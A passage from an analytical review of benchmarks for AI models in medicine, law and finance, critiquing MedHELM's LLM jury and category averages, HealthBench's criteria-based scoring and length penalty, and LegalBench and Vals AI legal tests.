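| Worst error | Missing a dangerous disease | Inventing or omitting a fact that changes treatment |
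| Who can catch it | A doctor who thinks of the disease, or perhaps nobody until the patient gets worse | Anyone qualified who has time to read the record |
| Data needed | What doctors knew at the time, and what the patient turned out to have | The whole record, and the needs of each kind of reader |
| Outcome that matters | The patient gets the right treatment in time | The next clinician makes a sound decision without rereading everything |

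Despite these differences, several methods work for testing both tasks. NOHARM, the benchmark of medical advice, uses precision and recall, and recall is calculated in the same way as coverage in the example of the two readers. Omissions caused most of the serious errors in both NOHARM and CREOLA, and counting only false statements would miss them. LLM judges also did better in both settings when they had a list of specific items to look for. Tests of both tasks can use the same rater training and the same statistics for measuring agreement between raters.

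A hospital could use one form, with headings for accuracy, completeness and harm, to assess both record summaries and lists of possible diagnoses, but the headings would not measure the same things in both tasks. Accuracy means matching the record in a summary and matching the patient's true condition in a diagnosis. A blood clot that the chart never mentions can therefore belong in a list of possible diagnoses but not in a summary.

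Completeness also means different things in diagnosis and summarisation. Du and colleagues note that researchers have used recall both to score diagnoses and to measure how complete an answer is. A recall of 80% could mean that a model misses one in five patients with a disease, or that its summaries leave out a fifth of the facts that readers need. The harm an omission does also depends on what the reader would know without the model. Omitting an allergy from a summary is less dangerous if the pharmacist always checks the chart, and so is omitting a disease from a list of possible diagnoses if the doctor has already thought of it. Severity scores from the two tasks are comparable only if the raters made similar assumptions about what the reader knows and will check.

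The line between the tasks is hardest to draw when a summary includes an inference. PDSQI-9 rewards some interpretation under "synthesized", but its raters agreed poorly on that item. They were unanimous about whether a patient's notes offered an opportunity for such synthesis for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study in which the share of notes flagged for errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences counted as supported by the source. A hospital therefore has to decide whether to allow such inferences before it can measure a summariser's accuracy.

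## MedHELM, one suite for 121 medical tasks

MedHELM, one of the suites that grew out of HELM, tests models on a range of medical jobs, including diagnosis, writing summaries, assigning billing codes and writing instructions for patients. A hospital with good tests for only the first two would have no way to check a model that does the others. Bedi, Cui and colleagues describe the suite in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, which Nature Medicine published online in January 2026.

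### The map of tasks

MedHELM starts, as HELM did, by classifying what could be tested. It groups 121 tasks, such as generating a differential diagnosis, into 22 subcategories, such as supporting diagnostic decisions. The subcategories belong to five categories: helping clinicians make decisions, writing clinical notes, informing and educating patients, assisting with medical research, and handling administration. The first draft of this classification came from the tasks in the JAMA review, which covered 519 studies and had the same first author as MedHELM.

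The team then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians sorted the names of the subcategories (21 at that stage) into the five categories, and 96.7% of their choices matched the team's. They also rated the list's coverage of routine medical work 4.21 out of 5 on average. Their comments led the team to expand the list from 98 tasks to 121.

The 96.7% shows that the names are clear, but the exercise was easy. Most people who can read the labels would put "documenting patient visits" under clinical note generation. The result doesn't show that two tasks in the same subcategory call for the same ability, or that a model's score on one is a good predictor of its score on the other. The survey was also not an outside review. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), which announced the first version of MedHELM, names 25 "survey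 contributors", nearly all of whom also co-wrote the Nature Medicine paper.

### 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks

The team turns a dataset into a benchmark by specifying the text the model receives, an instruction, a scoring method and usually a reference answer. In one example from Stanford HAI, the text describes a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure and a past bleed, and the instruction is to calculate his HAS-BLED score, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. GPT-4o gave the reference answer, 4, while a small model from Alibaba answered 3.

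The suite has 37 benchmarks. Nineteen already existed, including MedQA, five are new uses of existing data, and 13 are new. (The paper counts 13 open-ended and 22 closed-ended benchmarks, which makes only 35. Its chart of results shows 13 that a jury of models scored and 24 that software scored in other ways. The 22 is probably left over from an earlier version, since the methods section still mentions 35 datasets.)

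Anyone can download 16 of the benchmarks, and another seven require permission. The remaining 14 are private, mostly because they contain patients' records from Stanford. Keeping them private also prevents developers from training their models on the questions. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, including those in four of the five administrative benchmarks. Some private benchmarks also test very local skills. In one, the model decides whether a patient qualifies for referral to the Sequoia Clinic, which is of limited interest to hospitals elsewhere.

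Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues call full coverage. But 15 have only one, and that benchmark may test little of what the subcategory's name suggests. For example, "scheduling resources and staff" includes drawing up staff schedules and managing equipment, but its only benchmark tests whether a model can tell which patients are eligible for hospice care.

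The coverage of diagnosis is thin too. Two benchmarks cover support for diagnostic decisions. In one, the model does calculations such as the HAS-BLED score. In the other, it reads a note and decides whether the patient has a history of a condition, such as suicidal behaviour. Neither requires the model to list possible diagnoses, although that is one of the 121 tasks. Some exam questions elsewhere in the suite are about diagnosis, but they are multiple choice.

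Summarisation does better. One benchmark has 1,000 cases in which the model condenses a patient's notes into an account of the hospital stay, and others cover consultations and radiology reports. Even here, deciding which category a benchmark belongs to takes judgement. MedAlign, a set of instructions about long patient records, includes requests for summaries, but the team classed it as decision support because doctors would use the answers to choose treatments.

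### How nine models did

Bedi, Cui and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are of little help in deciding which model to buy now. They gave every model the same prompts. The win rate, a measure taken from HELM, is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. The last column leaves out the cost of scoring.

| Model | Win rate | Average score | Cost of its answers |
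|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | $892 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | $802 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | $780 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | $769 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 | $648 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | $43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 | $39 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | $173 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 | $360 |

The win rates make the models look further apart than the average scores do, because a win counts the same however small the margin. DeepSeek R1 won almost three times as many comparisons as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its average score was only 0.07 higher.

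The paper's cost comparison understates how much the models differ in cost. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the leaders at a 15% lower cost, $1,572 against $1,850 for DeepSeek R1. But around half of each total paid for the jury that scored the answers, which a hospital using the model would not need. Including the jury makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear to cost about twice as much as GPT-4o mini, when it costs 20 times as much without the jury.

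### Notes against billing codes

Bedi, Cui and colleagues converted all results to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them within each category. They conclude that models are best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration.

| Category | Benchmarks | Scored by the jury | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
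| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

The two categories with the highest scores are the two in which the jury did most of the scoring. This may be because models write well, but the jury's scale also makes high scores easier to get. Each jury score averages ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the three judges' average ratings for clarity were between 4.74 and 4.97. If a rating of 1 converts to 0 and a rating of 5 to 1, a perfectly clear note with the lowest ratings for accuracy and completeness would still score 0.33.

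Under exact matching, a clearly wrong answer scores zero, but a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will still average about 0.5. Guessing scores almost zero on billing codes, because the model has to pick the right codes from many thousands and its score combines precision and recall. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean a mediocre note, yes-or-no answers slightly better than guessing, or excellent work on billing codes.

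The same pattern appears within the clinical decision support category, where DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.84 on the two benchmarks that the jury scored and 0.67 on the other ten. The tasks differ as well as the scoring, so this doesn't prove that the jury was too generous. But it means we can't tell from these averages how much of the gap between notes and administration comes from the models.

Much of the reason for administration's low scores is the billing-code benchmark, on which the models scored between 0.19 and 0.35. Without it, the range for administration rises from 0.53–0.63 to 0.62–0.70, which overlaps heavily with the range for clinical decision support. A category score that mostly reflects trouble with billing could discourage a hospital that wants help with referrals.

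Comparing models within one benchmark is much safer than comparing categories, because all the models get the same questions and scoring. To compare categories, the team would need a measure that means the same thing in each, such as the share of notes or billing codes that staff judge they could use without correction.

### The jury and its test on 56 answers

The first version of MedHELM had no jury and scored free text with measures such as BERTScore, which barely separated the models. Stanford HAI reported that the best and worst models were less than 0.07 apart on 10 of 12 benchmarks.

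The jury consists of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each rates an answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. All three are also among the nine models ranked, so each helped grade its own answers.

To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three qualities. Thirty-one were notes that models wrote from consultations, and 25 were replies to patients' questions. The table gives each method's agreement with the clinicians as an ICC.

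| | All 56 | Notes | Replies to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues say that the jury scored higher than both the automatic measures and the agreement between clinicians. The sample is too small to support either claim. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which easily includes the other three figures. The jury also scored lower than ROUGE-L on notes and lower than BERTScore on replies.

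The comparison with clinicians favours the jury in another way. The team compared the jury with the average rating of the clinicians who had rated each answer, but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. Averages are steadier than individual ratings, so they were easier for the jury to agree with. Even 0.47 is poor by Koo and Li's rule, and it is the reliability of two ratings combined. The equivalent for a single rating is about 0.31.

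The test does support the claim that the jury's ratings tend to rise and fall with clinicians' ratings, at least when the two kinds of answer are taken together. For notes alone, the confidence interval starts at 0, so the test can't rule out a complete lack of agreement between the jury and the clinicians. Yet the jury scored every benchmark in the note-writing category. The other 11 benchmarks it scored, including the summaries of hospital stays, were not checked against clinicians' ratings.

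The test also doesn't measure whether the jury is too generous, because the team adjusted each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness before calculating agreement. That adjustment is reasonable for ranking answers, but a comparison between categories depends on how strict the jury is.

Two further checks provide only limited reassurance. The team reports that the results hardly changed across "all seven possible three-judge combinations". No pool of models yields exactly seven trios, but three judges can form seven juries of one, two or three members, so the team probably tested subsets of the same three judges without adding a new one. It also found that the jury gave similar scores whether or not the reference answer was faulty. This could mean that bad references don't affect the jury's scores, as the team believes, or that good references affect them too little.

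### Do general rankings carry over to medicine?

Bedi, Cui and colleagues argue that a model's general ranking doesn't predict its medical ranking. If it did, a hospital could skip most medical tests. The researchers compared MedHELM with LM Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on LM Arena but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o ranked in the 80th and the 56th.

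These percentiles come from very different groups. LM Arena ranked 224 models, many of them weak, while MedHELM ranked nine, most of them strong. A model can therefore have a high percentile on LM Arena and a much lower one on MedHELM just because its competitors are stronger. It makes more sense to compare the order of the paper's six models on each list.

| Model | LM Arena rank out of 224 | Order on LM Arena | Order on MedHELM |
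|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 4 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4o moved up one place, so its fall of 24 percentile points comes from the change in which models it was compared with. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped two places, and o3-mini rose three. The paper also gives five of these models' ranks on HELM, out of 51 models. GPT-4o was at the 51st percentile on HELM, slightly below its percentile on MedHELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from second of the five on HELM to last on MedHELM, while the other four stayed in the same order.

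The paper calls shifts of more than 20 points "clinically significant", but no patients were involved, and six models are too few to establish how well general rankings predict medical ones. The conclusion may still be right, and comparing two medical benchmarks gives better evidence for it. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks such as retrieving a patient's data and ordering tests. Its results include seven of MedHELM's nine models. o3-mini, which tied for first place on MedHELM, succeeded in 51.7% of MedAgentBench tasks, behind GPT-4o mini with 56.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, last on MedHELM, came third of the seven with 62.0%. If one medical ranking predicts another this poorly, a hospital has little reason to trust a general one.

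### Gaps in the suite, and BRIDGE

Bedi, Cui and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Most subcategories have only one benchmark. They checked the jury on only two benchmarks, and it uses the same criteria for every case in a benchmark, although criteria written for each case might work better. They did not systematically test calibration, so a hospital can't learn from MedHELM when to doubt a model's answer. They also did not test how doctors perform with a model's help.

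A second large medical suite, *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, and Wu, Gu and colleagues tested 52 models on it. Of the tasks, 68 come from health-record notes or published case reports and 19 from online consultations, so Bedi, Cui and colleagues are wrong to say that BRIDGE does not use real patient records. BRIDGE groups its tasks mainly by what the model does with the text, such as classifying it or extracting drug names, whereas MedHELM groups its tasks by their purpose in a hospital.

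The two suites can rank the same model very differently. When Wu, Gu and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 55.5 out of 100. Without examples it scored 43.8 and came third, just behind DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, which both scored 44.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last on MedHELM, which uses different tasks and prompts.

The same task can produce very different scores in different suites. MedHELM and Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025) both include summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American patient records. DeepSeek R1 scored about 0.73 on this task in MedHELM but 15.6 out of 100 on BRIDGE's leaderboard. Most of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, since the model is unlikely to have written summaries that were nearly five times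 better for one suite than for the other. Neither score shows whether the summaries are safe for a doctor to use.

### The leaderboards in 2026

BRIDGE's leaderboard had grown to 107 models by April 2026. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest score without examples in the prompt, at 46.7. That was only 2.5 points above the best score a year earlier, but the leaderboard does not include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

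HELM's official leaderboards no longer receive new evaluations, but MedHELM has continued separately. According to its software page, it is an independent project that maintains a medical leaderboard. Version 0.8.0 came out in September 2026, and the developers are considering adding HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. However, their installation guide covers only nine benchmarks, so a hospital that downloads the software gets a small part of the suite in the paper.

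Companies outside the project follow the ranking. For example, the drug company Roche posted a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026) about whose model would have the highest mean win rate at the end of May. A hospital may find the option to add its own tests more useful. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* explains how to do this with a prompt, a table of cases and a short settings file. The hospital can also write its own criteria for the jury.

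In one of the worked examples, judges rate a discharge summary written for patients on faithfulness, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness, each from 0 to 5. The software averages all the ratings with equal weight. A summary that scored 0 for safety and 5 for everything else would get 4 out of 5, so a hospital that uses this method should set a separate minimum for safety.

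## HealthBench, one scoring rule with criteria for each conversation

MedHELM's jury rates every answer on accuracy, completeness and clarity, whatever the patient's problem. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and one formula turns every list into a score. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes HealthBench as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Language models generated most of the conversations.

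Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a health worker, and the model under test writes the next reply. A second model, the grader, decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it.

### One formula for every conversation

A criterion carries positive points if a good answer would meet it and negative points if it describes a mistake. The formula is

score = points from the criteria the answer meets / all the positive points available

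Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain that is spreading to his arm.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | +7 | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| States as fact that he is having a heart attack | −6 | Yes |

The answer earns 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 15, so it scores 0.27. Without the claim about a heart attack, it would have scored 0.67.

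In another conversation, a doctor might ask the model to shorten a referral letter. The criteria would then be about the letter, such as whether it keeps the dose of every drug, but the score would be calculated the same way. OpenAI can therefore average the scores from emergencies and paperwork without finding one list of qualities that suits both. A single answer can score below zero, but the overall score can't, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's software.

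Every conversation has the same maximum score, but the value of a point depends on how many points are available. A 5-point criterion changes the score by 0.33 if 15 points are available and by 0.10 if 50 are. Two answers that both score 0.6 received the same share of their available points, but they may not be equally safe or useful.

Good points can also make up for mistakes. An answer that met all four criteria in the example would score 0.60, despite the claim about a heart attack. An answer that made no such claim and told the man to call an ambulance, but used medical jargon and left out the warning about driving, would score only 0.47. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory and uses a threshold in its own scoring.

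### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 verdicts collected from physicians on whether answers met a given criterion. The verdicts covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and that physicians had agreed were important. OpenAI scored the grader by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", where F1 combines precision and recall. Like kappa, macro F1 penalises a grader that approves everything. If 80% of the answers met a criterion, a grader that always said "met" would have an F1 of 0.89 for "met" but 0 for "not met", for an average of 0.44.

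GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707, so the figure is reproducible. But it covers only the 34 shared criteria, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria in that study each applied to only one conversation.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had physicians judge one model's answers to 77 of them against each conversation's criteria. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Measured by a version of F1, the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.756, while nine automatic graders' agreement with the final verdicts ranged from 0.795 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba.

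All nine graders therefore appear to beat the physicians, but the comparison favours the graders because the researchers had already settled the physicians' disagreements, just as averaged ratings favoured MedHELM's jury. The best grader's score for a single conversation differed from the physicians' by 0.144 on average. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but a grader that consistently scores too high will raise the overall score however many conversations there are.

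The choice of grader can change HealthBench scores considerably. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the grader on 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. On the hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The standard errors were about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the grader.

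### Bad criteria and missing ones

While adapting the conversations, Hisada and colleagues found mistakes in the original criteria. One list took away 8 points for first-aid advice that the patient needed. Another gave 7 points for telling a patient to stop a drug and took away 10 for the same advice, probably because several physicians had contributed to the list without reconciling their views.

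Other criteria were right in one country and wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, so the answer scored 0.51. With criteria adapted for Japan, it scored 0.84. Of 54 answers to this question from 18 models, none met the translated criterion and 48 met the adapted one.

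Yet the adaptation left about nine in ten pairs of models ranked in the same order. A translated benchmark may be good enough for comparing models in general, but a Japanese hospital could not use it to find out which answers are wrong, because many of the criteria, unlike the scoring formula, do not work in every country.

Even a correct list of criteria can miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had another model insert one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into each of a set of answers by o3. They then scored both versions. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result was that both versions got the same score.

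Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original scored higher than the flawed version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.599 for HealthBench and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians. HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per conversation, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample.

Physicians can anticipate some mistakes, such as telling a patient with a dangerous symptom to wait, but they can't list every wrong dose in advance. The researchers also tried checking each claim in an answer by searching the web. In pairs whose scores had tied, the web check caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. The inserted errors may also differ from models' own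 mistakes. Still, a high score is better evidence that an answer includes what physicians wanted than that it contains nothing dangerous.

*GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that generates its criteria from medical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no reason for its criteria or their weights. The objection to the criteria is weaker for HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a model, then manual checks, to compare that benchmark's 1,135 criteria with guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. The comparison doesn't explain the weights, such as why one criterion should be worth 7 points and another 3.

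### HealthBench Professional and its three uses

OpenAI also compared models with physicians on the original HealthBench. Physicians without AI scored 0.13. Those who could use answers from April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The low score for unaided physicians is weak evidence about their medical ability because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* points out, doctors don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

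HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has a stronger comparison. OpenAI assigned each task to a physician in a relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The tasks cover three uses:

- **care consultation**, such as working through possible diagnoses and treatments
- **writing and documentation**, which includes notes, summaries, billing codes and messages to patients
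- **medical research**, which means finding and combining evidence

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper, describes how OpenAI chose 525 examples from 15,079 candidates. About a third came from physicians who were trying to make the model fail, and the rest came from clinicians' ordinary use of ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical workers. At least three physicians reviewed each example. OpenAI then made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as among the candidates, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 59% of the answers in a normal working day would be good.

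The selection may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the difficulty ratings were based on how well those models had done. Choosing cases that one company's models do poorly on tends to lower their scores more than those of other models. This might partly explain why ChatGPT for Clinicians beat physicians by 69.0 to 55.7 on typical cases from ordinary use but had no clear lead on the difficult ones.

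The table gives OpenMFM's scores for each use. The overall scores are from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| Use | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 42.7 | About 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| Overall | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

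ChatGPT for Clinicians leads physicians by 15.3 points overall, but by 8.3 in consultations and 32.0 in writing. OpenMFM counts 142 writing tasks, about a quarter of the total. If the overall score is a plain average over tasks, they account for more than half of the overall lead. (OpenMFM's counts for the three uses add up to only 476, so the exact share is uncertain.)

The overall scores are even less helpful for choosing between OpenAI's two systems. ChatGPT for Clinicians beats GPT-5.4 by 10.9 points overall, but the two are level in consultations. These results give a hospital that wants help with diagnosis no reason to prefer ChatGPT for Clinicians.

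Physicians did worst at writing, which is odd because they write notes every day. Perhaps the criteria gave points for details that busy doctors leave out. The writing score of 64.1 also combines very different jobs, so a hospital that wants summaries of patients' records can't tell from it whether the system is good at summaries or at messages to patients.

### The length adjustment

Long answers have an advantage under this kind of scoring, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

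adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

If two models both have a raw score of 60, but one writes 2,000 characters per answer and the other 6,000, their adjusted scores are 60 and 48.2.

The size of the penalty seems reasonable for GPT-5.4. When OpenAI raised the model's verbosity setting from low to medium, the answers grew by about 1,300 characters and the raw score rose by 3.9 points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, which removes almost all of the gain.

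In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the adjustment lowered the model's score on HealthBench Professional from 73.4 to 59.8. That 13.6-point drop implies that its answers averaged about 6,600 characters, or roughly a thousand words. OpenAI published a separate adjustment for the original HealthBench, which lowered the model's score on that benchmark from 67.1 to 57.8.

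A fixed penalty for length can't be right for every use, because it treats all answers of the same length alike. A thousand words is far too long for a doctor who wants to check a dose, but might be appropriate for a review of the evidence on a rare disease.

Adjusted scores from different companies are not comparable either. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.8 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, but Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and OpenAI used GPT-5.4. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 and warns readers not to compare it with Anthropic's figures.

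### Objections to HealthBench

The 2025 MedHELM preprint argues that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive and risk-averse answers. The mix of criteria gives this some support, since 39% concern completeness and only 8% concern communication quality. The length adjustment reduces the advantage of padding, but a short answer can still be too cautious, for example by sending everyone with a headache to the emergency department.

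Physicians can penalize excessive caution by writing negative criteria. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about urging emergency care without good reason, the grader detected 86.4% of the cases in which they had inserted that error. So if HealthBench is biased towards caution, the bias comes more from the criteria physicians chose to write than from the scoring formula.

MedHELM also says that HealthBench doesn't represent how clinicians work with an assistant, or structured tasks such as writing notes. The second criticism is overstated, since 477 of the 5,000 conversations involve health data and documentation. The first is harder to answer, because the model writes only one reply. It can earn points for asking a good question but never has to use the answer. SDBench, the diagnosis test in which a model has to request each finding, covers this skill much better. HealthBench Professional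 helps by using clinicians' real conversations, but it leaves out work inside a hospital's record system and the rules of particular institutions, and it can't show what a doctor would do after reading the reply.

The Decoder raises a different problem, that OpenAI built the test and then used it to promote its own product. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that physicians' feedback on the company's models' answers becomes criteria for judging whether answers are accurate, safe and clear. OpenAI's idea of a good answer may therefore shape both its models and its tests, even if nobody trains a model on the benchmark itself.

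OpenAI's best reply is that it published the conversations and criteria, so others can run the test with a different grader. Hisada and colleagues did this with their Japanese version, using Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the grader. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.627) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.613) came first and second, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol (0.574), so any advantage the test gives OpenAI was not enough to put its model first.

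But publishing the criteria lets developers train models to satisfy them. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects in which training on similar criteria raised HealthBench scores, and another study in which such training made answers more complete but less factually accurate. A hospital could avoid this by writing private criteria for its own conversations and scoring the answers with HealthBench's formula. It could not then compare its results with anyone else's.

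## Law, finance and GDPval's 44 occupations

Legal work divides much as medical work does. Deciding whether a contract lets one company inspect another's accounts is like summarising a patient's record, because the answer is in the document. Advising someone whether she can sue is more like diagnosis, because the lawyer also has to know the local law and find out facts that nobody has written down. Tests of legal AI mostly used short passages at first and have since moved towards research and finished documents.

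### LegalBench's 162 tasks

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) collected 162 tasks from 36 sources for *LegalBench*. They published a call for tasks in August 2022, and the legal scholars, practising lawyers and other researchers who contributed became co-authors, bringing the total to 40. Contributors chose tasks that seemed useful in practice or that measured a skill they found interesting. This is a good way to find relevant questions, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of legal work.

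LegalBench's classification builds on a method that American lawyers call IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. Suppose Amy sues a company in federal court, and the issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from a Supreme Court case, is that this is the place from which senior officers direct the company. To apply the rule, a lawyer notes that the chief executive and the board work in California, even though the company sells most of its goods in Texas. The conclusion is that the principal place of business is in California. LegalBench tests these four skills separately, and also tests how well a model interprets legal texts and understands legal arguments.

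About 73% of the tasks involve interpretation, and 112 of the 162 have a yes-or-no answer. In a typical task, the model reads one clause and decides whether it gives a company the right to audit the other side's books. For tasks on applying a rule, Guha and colleagues graded each explanation for both correctness and analysis. An answer that restates the rule and the facts and gives the right outcome contains no errors, but it fails on analysis because it doesn't explain how the facts lead to the outcome.

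Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench's tasks use short documents, lean towards American law and contracts, and have clear right answers. Much of what clients pay for is advice on questions where lawyers disagree. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can sort clauses but weak evidence that it can advise a client. LegalBench is still used as a general ranking of models. The testing company Vals AI, on its page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, ranks that July 2026 model tenth of 151 on the benchmark.

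### From clauses to finished legal work

Vals AI also tests commercial products for lawyers. For its February 2025 report, it tested products including CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters and Vincent AI from vLex on tasks such as extracting information from documents and summarising them. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, it tested ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law for a second report in October 2025.

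*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* explains that all four AI tools scored higher than a comparison group of lawyers but struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions. ChatGPT did well despite not being a legal product. The market leaders were missing, so the Vals report can't help a law firm choose between them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then did not want its results made public. If companies can keep bad results private, the published ones will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

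A newer test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, requires models to produce finished legal documents. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, created it, and the testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, three graders check each document against a list of criteria, and the task's score is the share of graders who find that the document meets every one. A document with a material hallucination, meaning an invention that matters, scores zero.

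Suppose a memo about a lease meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria. It would score 95% under HealthBench's formula and zero under Harvey's test. Harvey's test would also give zero to a memo that met all 20 criteria but cited a clause that doesn't exist, while HealthBench's formula would deduct points only if someone had written a criterion covering that error. Harvey's test makes sense for work that a lawyer wants to send to a client, but it is less helpful for a lawyer who plans to edit a draft, because a memo with one small omission scores the same as a useless one.

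### Finance, where tests and controls barely meet

Finance has its own broad suites. Xie, Han and colleagues (2024) called their financial benchmark, *FinBen*, "holistic", the same word used for HELM. Sixteen months later, 13 of them co-wrote *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a financial benchmark that covers several languages and kinds of input and takes account of difficulty. A bank should therefore check whether a suite described as "holistic" covers its customers' languages and the charts and scanned forms its staff handle.

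More general tests of business work also cover some banking tasks, and their scoring rules differ widely. Artificial Analysis runs both tests in this table.

| Test | What the model does | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
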